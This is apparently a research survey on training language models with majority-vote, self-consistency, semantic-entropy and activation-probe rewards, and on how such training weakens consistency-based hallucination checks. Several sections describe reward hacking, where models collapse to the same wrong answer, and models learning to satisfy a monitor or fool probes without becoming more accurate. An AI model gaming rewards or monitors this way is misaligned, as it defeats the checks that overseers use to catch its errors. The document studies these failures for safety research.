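The models in the ground-truth column were trained on the test answers, so their accuracy is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison. The gap between the last two columns still roughly shows how much accuracy a model loses by relying on its own votes. The gap is about 40 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and only 1 point for Qwen3-8B.

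Yang and colleagues also tracked the majority ratio, the share of samples that give the most common answer, while training Qwen2.5-7B. It rose much faster under the majority vote than under the ground-truth reward and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy levelled off at around update 125. They infer that voting favours consistent wrong answers over correct ones. They did not split the ratio by correctness, but arithmetic supports part of this inference. The share of samples that give a wrong majority answer is at least the majority ratio minus the accuracy. For example, if the ratio ended at 90% and accuracy at 22%, at least 68% of samples gave a wrong majority answer.

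Shafayat and colleagues ran their own version of this training on AIME 2024 and found that the model then gave the same answer every time to nearly every question. They don't treat this as a problem because they were concerned with accuracy, which had improved. But such uniform answers are close to the worst case for a consistency check. Their model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which Yang and colleagues measured 25.8% accuracy after TTRL. If the two runs ended at similar accuracy, which is uncertain because their settings differed, the model was repeating the same wrong answer on about 22 of the 30 questions.

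When a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, the error rate among its consistent answers equals its overall error rate. A self-consistency check would pass every answer, and at 26% accuracy about three quarters of them would be wrong. The original model got 11% right, but its errors probably varied enough for a check to flag most of them. Training more than doubled the number of right answers but left the check unable to flag the remaining errors. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so the numbers would be less extreme on easier questions.

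He and colleagues' run on 32 wrong-majority problems comes closest to directly measuring agreement on wrong answers, and their reward accuracy measures the same thing across whole training sets. Yang and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy but not how much they overlapped. The main comparisons by Shafayat and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues are between majority-vote reward and test accuracy, which were measured on different problems, so they show collapse clearly but provide little evidence about individual questions.

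### Conditions under which training did not collapse

Whether training ended in reward hacking depended on the number of different problems. He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO with 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The result held across three random seeds for the subsets they repeated. They attribute it to how far training moves the model. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that with a small set the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour, whereas a large set pushes it towards a general habit of agreeing. A twofold difference seems modest for separating stable runs from reward hacking, so this explanation needs more support.

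Training on a small set of problems doesn't protect the disagreement signal. In a run with 32 problems and 600 updates, each problem went through 600 majority votes, and theory predicts complete sharpening under those conditions. The majority-vote reward did approach 1. Most of the majority answers were presumably right, because the ground-truth reward stayed high, but the model would have learned to repeat any wrong ones consistently too.

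Shafayat and colleagues recommend early stopping, in which a developer tracks accuracy on a small set of labelled problems during training and keeps the version of the model that scored highest. Accuracy peaked at almost the same update on all their test sets, and holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find the peak. Early stopping prevents severe collapse, but wrong answers can still converge while accuracy rises, as they did in He and colleagues' run on wrong-majority problems.

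Another remedy is to take the votes from the original model once and keep them as fixed labels. The current model then can't influence its own targets, so it can't earn more reward by drifting towards a constant answer. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, training was stable and accuracy was about the same as with fresh votes. But where a fixed label is wrong, the reward still pushes every sample towards the same error.

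Training on easier problems also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by how often the original model was right or by the size of its majority. Neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed in three passes through this third, which is about as much training as one pass through the full set. Accuracy was comparable to that of ground-truth training on all of DAPO. When they chose problems by how often the model was right, the majority-vote reward quickly came close to 1 and then settled around 0.9. They suspect that the model had little left to gain from reward hacking, but note that a longer run could still collapse. Choosing by the size of the majority needs no labels, but it also favours problems on which the model is confidently wrong.

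A model's earlier training can also determine whether training with majority voting helps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing from it in Rahman and colleagues' tests. They then took the corresponding base model, trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. After that, majority voting improved its accuracy substantially. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. They compared these models only by accuracy, so it is unclear whether the earlier training reduced the errors the model makes consistently or only increased its right answers.

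Yang and colleagues tried to limit agreement. Their method weakens the update for any question on which the number of different answers is at most a tenth of the number of samples. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the full method, which also weights votes by the model's confidence, made the majority ratio rise more slowly and level off well below its value under TTRL. The penalty itself added between 0.1 and 1.0 points to average accuracy, depending on the model, so reducing agreement did not lower accuracy here. But training with the penalty still pushes the model towards the majority answer, only less strongly, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether the remaining disagreement helped to identify errors.

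A developer can also use a reward other than agreement. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After solving a puzzle, the model received a second prompt asking whether its solution was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped at around update 200, as the model began to exploit its own verdicts, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the number of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-following version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just above 60% to over 80%. This works because checking a sum is much easier than finding it. Checking the year a railway closed is no easier than recalling it, and a model that believes a wrong year is likely to approve it.

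Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, rephrase each question and use the majority answer to one wording as the label for the other. A model then earns nothing for an answer that depends on the wording. They also tested labels from a slowly updated copy of the model, and a combination of both. Their runs on Qwen3-8B-Base used the MATH problems:

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Majority vote | Rephrased questions | Ground-truth reward |
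|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 27.8 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| AMC | 20.9 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 54.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 17.2 |

Rephrasing beat plain majority voting on three of these four tests and was slightly worse on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed other self-rewarding methods by an average of 3.31% across their maths tests and did not collapse. MATH is a fairly mild test of stability, since plain majority voting was also stable there in Shafayat and colleagues' shorter runs.

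These accuracy figures don't measure how often the model repeats its errors. Rephrasing the question should remove rewards for answers that change with the wording, but a wrong answer that the model favours under both wordings still earns the full reward, as does a constant answer such as 0. The method could also weaken a consistency check that rewords the question before drawing new samples, because the model has learned to give the same answer across wordings too.

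## Measurements of why wrong majority votes can still improve a model

According to the question-by-question theory, a majority-vote reward can at best make a model give its most common answer every time. But *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) found that training on the test questions could make a model more accurate than the votes it learned from. The majority of 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 test problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. If the model had learned about each problem only from the votes on that problem, the wrong majorities should have stayed wrong.

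Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain such gains by looking at the whole update instead of one question. A training step adds up the evidence from many questions and changes parameters they all share, so a wrong label on one question may do little damage, provided that errors on different questions don't push the model in the same direction. Their measurements are the best evidence that majority votes can stand in for correct answers.

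### How little a question affects its own answer

Every sampled answer has a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that answer more likely. GRPO, the training method that Wilson and colleagues used, subtracts the question's average reward from each answer's reward, multiplies the answer's gradient by the difference, and sums the results over the batch to get the update.

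In a test on eight questions, moving Qwen3-1.7B-Base a small step along a question's own gradient changed its output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as moving it the same distance along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64, a question's own gradient accounted for between 0.18% and 0.83% of the change in the output on that question, depending on the model.

These percentages understate the effect of the question's own gradient. The measure of change grew a hundredfold when the step grew tenfold, so it is proportional to the square of the shift. Taking square roots shows that this gradient causes a shift about 4% to 9% as large as the total, which is still small.

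The share also depends heavily on batch size. With 16 questions per update, it was 0.9% and 3.4% on two Qwen models but 26% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per update. He and colleagues' closest tests of the theory trained on one question at a time, so each update came entirely from that question's gradient. The question-by-question theory fits those conditions much better than it fits large, varied batches.

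In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions for which at least one of the sixteen samples was right. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update would still raise the probability of a correct answer on 82% of these questions. Nearly all of the upward effect came from the other questions in the batch, and their contribution was almost the same as under a ground-truth reward.

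### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_mv = (1 − β) · G_truth + E

G_mv is the majority-vote update, G_truth is the ground-truth update on the same samples, and E is the part of G_mv at right angles to G_truth. Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the ground-truth step missing from G_mv, and its effect is much like that of a lower learning rate. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_truth, and it measures how far the update moves the model off the ground-truth direction.

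Whether misdirection survives depends on how the errors add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 pointing in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, because they mostly cancel. If they all point the same way, the sum has length 100. Wilson and colleagues derive

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch and ε the fraction with a wrong majority. The typical lengths of the errors and of the ground-truth gradients are s_e and s_g. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g are, roughly, the average cosine between two questions' errors and between two questions' ground-truth gradients. (The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.)

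Suppose half of all majorities are wrong, errors and ground-truth gradients are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.02. The formula then gives these values of R:

| Questions per update | Errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the ground-truth gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 |

A big enough batch removes the misdirection, however many labels are wrong, but only if the errors don't share a direction.

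### The comparison on five models

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every answer they sampled from three Qwen and two Llama models on maths problems. They could then compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same samples.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between two questions' ground-truth gradients was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the majority-vote errors, the corresponding averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, no higher than a purely random reward would give. The errors were therefore close to the first column of the table.

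Even two ground-truth updates differ when they come from different questions, with a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues therefore compared the majority-vote update from one half of the questions with the ground-truth update from the other half, and corrected for how well each reward's own updates agreed across halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. The corrected cosines for all five models were between 1.00 and 1.01, although the uncertainty range for the smaller Llama model extends down to 0.92. These corrected values describe an unlimited batch. On the first real batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the uncorrected cosine was 0.93, or about 22 degrees.

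The main comparison leaves out questions on which all sixteen samples earned the same ground-truth reward, because the ground-truth gradient is zero for them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. Judging from the paper's other counts, the model got nearly all of these wrong on every attempt. These questions matter for error detection because majority-vote training still reinforces the most common answer to each. With them included, the corrected cosine was 0.985, but misdirection on the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

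Oddly, these questions also pushed the model further in the ground-truth direction. The majority-vote update's component along that direction rose from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the ground-truth step. Formatting may be the reason, since at the start only 67% of the responses had a readable final answer, and an unreadable answer earns nothing under either reward. Rewarding the majority answer, even a wrong one, therefore trains the model to finish with a readable answer. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, part of the agreement between the two updates has little to do with knowing the correct answer.

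### Random and patterned label errors

Flipping each ground-truth reward at random with probability ε gives right answers an average reward of 1 − ε and wrong answers an average of ε. With 30% flips, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 0.4. The expected update therefore shrinks by 60% but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues measured corrected cosines of 1.00 to 1.04 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base for flip rates from 5% to 30%.

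They then flipped the same fractions of rewards by a rule, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The cosine was 0.77 with 10% of rewards flipped and 0.29 with 20%. At 31% it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from correct answers. Ordinary majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the samples in this test, and its cosine was 0.997.

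Full training runs on programming tasks suggest that models can tolerate moderate rates of random reward errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B while randomly inverting the rewards for whole groups of samples. Scores stayed within about one point of the clean run up to a 20% error rate and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. When a small language model judged the code instead of real tests, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. That judge's errors weren't random, but the comparison rests on one run and doesn't separate the effect of the errors' pattern from the effect of their number. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the errors in real training labels as often systematic, so the results for random flips may not apply to them.

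### Gains and losses over twenty steps

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same maths problems in the same order, once with each reward. Each training step used 256 problems and 16 samples per problem. They tested both models on MATH-500, drawing 64 samples per problem.

On the 134 hardest test problems, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority was right on 13 of those, or 20%, compared with the 7% expected from drawing new samples alone. Three of the other 68 problems went from right to wrong. The model hadn't trained on these problems, apart from a few near-duplicates that made no real difference, so the corrections must have come from training on other questions. This is the clearest evidence against the view that majority-vote training affects each question only separately.

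On the full test set, majority-vote training raised single-sample accuracy by 24 points, about 90% of the 26-point gain from training with the ground-truth reward. It raised majority accuracy only from 0.747 to 0.772, about a quarter of the gain from ground-truth training, which reached 0.845. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model giving its existing majority answers more often. After majority-vote training, the majority was still wrong on about 23% of the problems.

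Wilson and colleagues saw the same thing more directly on the training problems, where they tracked the gap between the majority-vote reward and accuracy. The two are equal when the majority answer is right, so the gap comes entirely from questions with a wrong majority. If seven of sixteen samples give the wrong majority answer and three give the right one, the reward is 7/16, the accuracy is 3/16 and the gap is 4/16. Averaged over all questions, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 under majority-vote training and stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 under ground-truth training. With majority-vote training, more of the model's answers matched wrong majorities while its test scores improved.

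A gap of 0.15 wouldn't by itself make a consistency check fail. About 65% of the training questions had a wrong majority, so on those questions the wrong answer's average lead over the right one grew from roughly 14 to 23 points. Ten sampled answers would still differ on most of these questions, though the average could hide some on which the model had become nearly unanimous.

Another change favours the check. On the same 256 questions, the number with a wrong majority and at least one right sample rose from 41 to 81, and the samples for such questions disagree by definition. The model presumably used to get most of the extra questions wrong every time. Wilson and colleagues didn't run a consistency check on either model, so it is unclear which of these changes would affect its AUROC more.

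Agreement also rose in the ground-truth run, where the majority answer's share of readable samples went from 38% to 55% while the majority was still right on about 35% of questions. Since the gap barely moved, the extra agreement must have been mostly on right answers. An auditor who saw only the agreement rates could easily mistake one run for the other.

### Longer runs and repeated questions

The result covers only 20 training steps of 256 problems each, or 5,120 problems. That equals 320 updates in Shafayat and colleagues' runs, where accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 updates. The models and problems differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before accuracy would have started to decline. They trained only one model, with two runs per reward, and note that Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness.

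Wilson and colleagues also measured whether errors cancel from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the ground-truth updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch didn't close the gap to the ground-truth run, so noise in individual steps isn't the only cause of the gap, and they don't have a full explanation for it.

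Later in training, the errors can come to share a direction. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that the number of different final answers in each batch fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. Because this error is the same on every question, a larger batch strengthens it.

Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when training repeats the same questions many times, because each question's small effect on the model can then build up. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through this kind of training. Across three models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, and the models newly learned only 0.7%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 54% of problems, while the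 overall score looked stable or slightly better. On the problems that ended badly, the right answer won 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third.

Repetition may be only part of the explanation, since Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems. The model already answered about three quarters of them reliably before training, so the votes mostly reinforced right answers.

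In the worst case, agreement among a model's samples no longer indicates that an answer is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 30 contest problems for up to 240 passes through the set (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*). The share of samples giving the most common answer approached 1, but that answer was almost never right.

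### What this implies for factual questions

Wilson and colleagues measured only maths, and they expect majority votes to do worse in domains with widely shared misconceptions. Their formula suggests that unrelated facts would also be a problem. Maths problems share methods, so their ground-truth gradients have a common direction that outgrows the errors in larger batches. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, so the ground-truth gradients may share no direction. If the errors share none either, ρ_g and ρ_e are both zero and the formula reduces to R² = ε · s_e² / s_g², which doesn't depend on the batch size. In the example with half the majorities wrong, R then stays at 0.71 for any batch size.

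There is some evidence that votes help less on knowledge questions. When Wang and colleagues applied majority-vote training to five models, accuracy rose by 4.7 to 17.1 points on MATH-500 but changed by only −0.8 to +2.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice and the models started near the 25% expected from guessing, so difficulty alone could explain the small gains.

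Different models share some of their wrong answers to factual questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. This shows that different models make the same mistake on a given question, whereas misdirection requires one model's mistakes to push in the same direction across questions. A habit of choosing the most familiar-sounding option would cause both, but misconceptions need not all work this way.

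When every sample gives the same wrong answer, all of them earn the same reward, so neither a majority-vote reward nor a ground-truth reward can correct it directly. Only training on other questions could, and that may not help with an isolated fact. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical sets, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

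## Training for factual accuracy with a consistency score or a detector as the reward

Developers who want a model to state fewer false facts often have no known answers to check its answers against. They can instead run an error detector on the model's answers and reward those it doesn't flag. If the detector is a consistency check, a model can earn this reward by giving the same guess every time, or by avoiding topics on which its answers vary.

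### Passing a consistency check is the same as agreeing

Suppose a model answers the railway question eight times, giving 1952 four times, 1949 twice, and 1954 and 1961 once each. A check like SelfCheckGPT scores each answer by the share of the other seven that disagree with it. An answer of 1952 scores 4/7, or 0.57, and the single 1954 scores 1. A developer who trains the model to get past this check uses the negative of the score as the reward, so 1952 earns −0.57. A developer who rewards agreement gives each answer the share of the others that match it, so 1952 earns 3/7, or 0.43. The two rewards differ by 1 for every answer:

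reward for passing the check = −(1 − agreement) = agreement − 1

GRPO and similar methods subtract the group's average reward, which removes the constant. Both developers then make the same update, although one aimed to reduce hallucinations and the other to increase consistency. The theory of agreement rewards, including those based on semantic entropy, therefore applies to both.

Drawing the comparison samples from a frozen copy of the original model slows the drift towards 1952 but doesn't prevent it. The reward for each year then stays the same. If the samples come from the model in training instead, the reward for 1952 grows as 1952 becomes more common. With the settings of the earlier example, five updates raise the share of 1952 from 0.40 to 0.57 with the frozen copy and to 0.66 with the model in training.

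*Position* (2026) argues that developers should train for self-consistency much more widely. It proposes judging groups of answers together, for example by checking whether a model's answer changes with the way a user frames the question. This often needs no outside source of truth, which makes the approach easier to apply, but an error that the model repeats across the group also passes, as with the rephrased questions in the maths runs.

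### Scoring claims by resampling

An early example of this kind of training is the work of Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, which first appeared in 2023. They wanted to reduce false claims in short biographies and medical answers without human labels. Their reference-free variant works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt at temperature 1, ten for a biography and six for a medical question.
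2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each answer into single claims and turn each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. Sample 20 answers to each of these questions from Llama-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, and group the ones that match.
4. Score the claim by the share of the largest group ("maximum confidence") or by the sum of the squared shares ("expected confidence"), then average over all claims in the answer.
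5. For every pair of answers to a prompt, mark the one with the higher average as preferred, and train on the pairs with DPO.

If 14 of the 20 answers give 1955 and the other 6 give 1953, the claim scores 0.7 by the first formula and 0.58 by the second. Both formulas depend only on the question, so a biography that says 1953 gets the same score as one that says 1955. The training therefore favours biographies that mention things on which Llama-1-7B answers consistently, and doesn't directly favour the more common year. A biography can raise its score by leaving out the date.

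The method assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. A self-consistent error breaks this assumption for that question, because all 20 answers agree and the false claim gets the maximum score of 1.

In the reference-based variant, a version of Llama-1-7B fine-tuned for fact-checking judges whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim. The rest of the procedure is the same. These are the average numbers of right and wrong claims per answer, with maximum confidence as the reference-free score:

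| Model and training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-1-7B, scored against Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-1-7B, scored by resampling | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, scored against Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
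| Llama-2-7B, scored by resampling | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Resampling reduced wrong claims in all four comparisons. In biographies it also reduced correct claims, by 28% for Llama-1 and 13% for Llama-2, as one would expect if the model learned to leave out uncertain details. Scoring against Wikipedia reduced errors without reducing correct claims. Tian and colleagues report that their method lowered the error rate by 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions compared with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own preference-tuned version, but those figures are for the Wikipedia variant. Resampling lowered the error rate by about 4% and 23%.

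These tests favor the Wikipedia variant because the same fact-checking tool supplied its training signal and counted the errors. But human raters who checked 25 answers per model also found that its share of correct claims rose, from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. GPT-4's error counts also broadly matched the tool's across the models, including those trained by resampling, so the reductions in error are probably real for both variants.

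It is less clear what kind of errors remain. If the reference-free training works by steering the model away from details it is uncertain about, the remaining errors should more often be ones the model repeats. In a sample biography from the resampling variant, the model dates Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* to 2012, although it came out in 2017. A single biography doesn't show whether the model would give 2012 every time.

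### Rewarding statements that recur

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) drops GPT-3.5 from the process and rewards repetition more directly. The method samples 30 answers to a question, treats every sentence as one fact, and uses a small language model to group sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains a point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses a point for each of the others. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

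A minimum of two members is very easy to meet. If a model makes a particular false statement in a tenth of its answers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the other 29 answers contains it too. The statement would then usually earn a point.

The method still improved accuracy. The share of claims in biographies that Wikipedia supported rose from 41.7% to 51.8% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 55.9% to 58.0% for Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the gain on Phi-3-mini. Lowering the original model's temperature never brought the share above 43.2%, and training it to prefer the shortest answer gave 42.8%. So the training probably did more than make the model's answers less random or shorter.

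Chen and colleagues then repeated the procedure, starting from the trained Phi-3-mini. The consistency score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but the share of supported claims fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. The number of claims per biography rose from 67 to 81, so the number of wrong claims rose from roughly 32 to 42. They suspect overfitting to the training questions. Length may also play a part, since the score adds up points over sentences and a longer answer can collect more of them. A higher score with less accurate answers is what one would expect from Goodhart's law, but the evidence is one extra round of training with one small model.

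Another successor, *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), uses agreement to train models that describe images. It turns facts from a long description into yes-or-no questions and builds DPO pairs based on whether the model's short answers agree with the description. The method would miss an error if the model misread the image the same way both times.

Several methods avoid this problem by using an outside source of truth. *Mask-DPO* (2025) puts a reference document in the prompt when it generates the preferred answers, and reports a factuality score of 25.6%, compared with 22.7% for Tian and colleagues' method on the same test. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards each sentence of a model's reasoning that the supplied evidence supports. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an intermediate case because it rewards agreement with the base model's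 knowledge, but only after verifying that knowledge. Verification can stop a misconception that the model repeats consistently from becoming a training target, which an agreement score alone can't do.

### Teaching a model to abstain

A developer can also train a model to say that it doesn't know. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used semantic entropy to choose which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct should respond to this way. For each of 2,000 training questions per dataset, they drew ten samples at temperature 1 and one "standard" answer at temperature 0.1. If the semantic entropy was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise it was the standard answer, whether right or wrong.

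A self-consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, so it falls below any threshold and becomes the training target. The method therefore can't teach the model to abstain on such questions, and if anything it reinforces the error.

A high threshold can also make varying errors consistent. In the earlier bridge example, six of ten samples gave 1931, and the entropy was 0.90. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25. At a threshold of 1.0, the model would count as confident on this question, and training would push it towards 1931. If the bridge opened in 1934, a consistency check would then be less likely to catch the error.

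At the lowest threshold, 0.25, only unanimous answers pass, because even a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33. In the invented audit, the samples varied on 440 of the 1,000 questions before training. A model that learned to abstain on exactly those 440 would make 60 errors instead of 300. All 60 would be self-consistent, so a consistency check on the answered questions would have an AUROC of 0.5. The error rate among consistent answers would still be 10.7%, so this isn't erosion in the sense used so far. Running the same check again adds nothing because the model already abstains on every question the check would flag.

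The audit also shows the price, since the model would no longer give 200 right answers. Tjandra and colleagues take such losses into account with a measure they call the accuracy-engagement distance:

AED = √(I² + (D − C)²) / (√2 · D)

Here D is the number of questions, C the number answered correctly and I the number answered incorrectly. The AED runs from 0 for a model that answers everything correctly to 1 for one that answers everything incorrectly. In the audit, abstaining on all 440 questions would raise the AED from 0.30 to 0.36, making the model worse by this measure.

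On the test sets, the best version of the method had an average AED 4% to 10% below the original model's. The paper's highlighted reduction of up to 30.1% is relative to an older method, which measures entropy over strings instead of meanings and, on long answers, did worse than no training.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) applies the idea in reinforcement learning. The model labels each answer "sure" or "unsure", and the reward depends on whether the label fits the number of sampled answers with the same meaning. If all the samples share the same wrong answer, the reward trains the model to label it "sure".

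### Detectors that read a model's activations

A detector can read a model's internal activations instead of comparing samples. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, trained small classifiers called probes to do this and used their scores as rewards. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, on about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the claims used to train the probes.

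One probe locates factual claims in the text, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is these scores multiplied by ratings of legibility and relevance.

The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the later text more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions resolving the flagged claims themselves. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, the effect on later text reduced the original Gemma's hallucinations by 24.9% without any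 reinforcement learning. Much of the 58% reduction therefore depends on running the monitor while the model writes.

The 10% is still informative, because the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 against 63.6). Unlike the model that Tian and colleagues trained by resampling, it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims.

As the model in training wrote its corrections, software ran the same text through a frozen copy of Gemma, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. If the probes had read the activations of the model in training, that model could have raised its reward by changing its internal representations while its text stayed just as false. With a frozen copy, only a change in the text can raise the reward, though the new text could still mislead the copy.

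After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections. The probes still worked, and the rates of successful corrections and retractions were about the same as with the frozen copy, though the team used only one random seed.

The evidence on the monitoring probes is weaker. They read the trained model's activations at test time and caught 56% of its hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues had earlier measured an AUROC of 0.94 for the probe that classifies claims, but they used the original model's activations, and Gemini marked where each claim began and ended. These figures can't show whether training weakened the monitor. The training also never rewarded or penalised the model for the monitor's scores, so we can infer little from the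 result about what would happen if it did.

Models can learn to satisfy a monitor without improving the behaviour it was meant to measure. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this in their setup, but they accept that more training might produce it.

They also graded the final answers with Gemini and web search, not with the probes. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the choice of grader matters. After DPO training on 21,000 preference pairs, a small Qwen model's rate of detected hallucinations fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. But the detector that measured this drop had been trained on examples from the same source as the preference pairs. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a fully held-out test, so an unknown part of the drop may come from text that scores better on the detector without being more accurate.

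### A reward that treats right and wrong agreement differently

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, come closest to measuring how training affects a consistency check on factual questions. They trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, with eight samples per question. They trained one version of each model with only a ground-truth reward and another with an added reward for agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones.

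Suppose the railway closed in 1954, and of eight samples five say 1952, two say 1954 and one says 1949. Each 1952 answer matches four of the other seven, so its extra reward is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. The 1949 answer matches none, so its extra reward is 1. Each 1954 answer matches one of the other seven, so it earns 1/7 on top of the ordinary reward for being right. The more common wrong answer therefore earns less than the rarer one, whereas a majority vote would favor it.

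Yu and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers, averaged over HotpotQA and three sets of questions that they did not train on:

| Model family | AUROC before training | After ground-truth reward | After adding the agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

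They argue that a ground-truth reward alone lets a model learn to repeat one wrong answer, because every wrong answer earns zero whether or not it matches the others. Their averages don't show much damage from this. The AUROC rose in six of the twelve combinations of model and question set and fell in the other six. The largest fall was from 0.736 to 0.696, for Llama on a set of open-domain questions.

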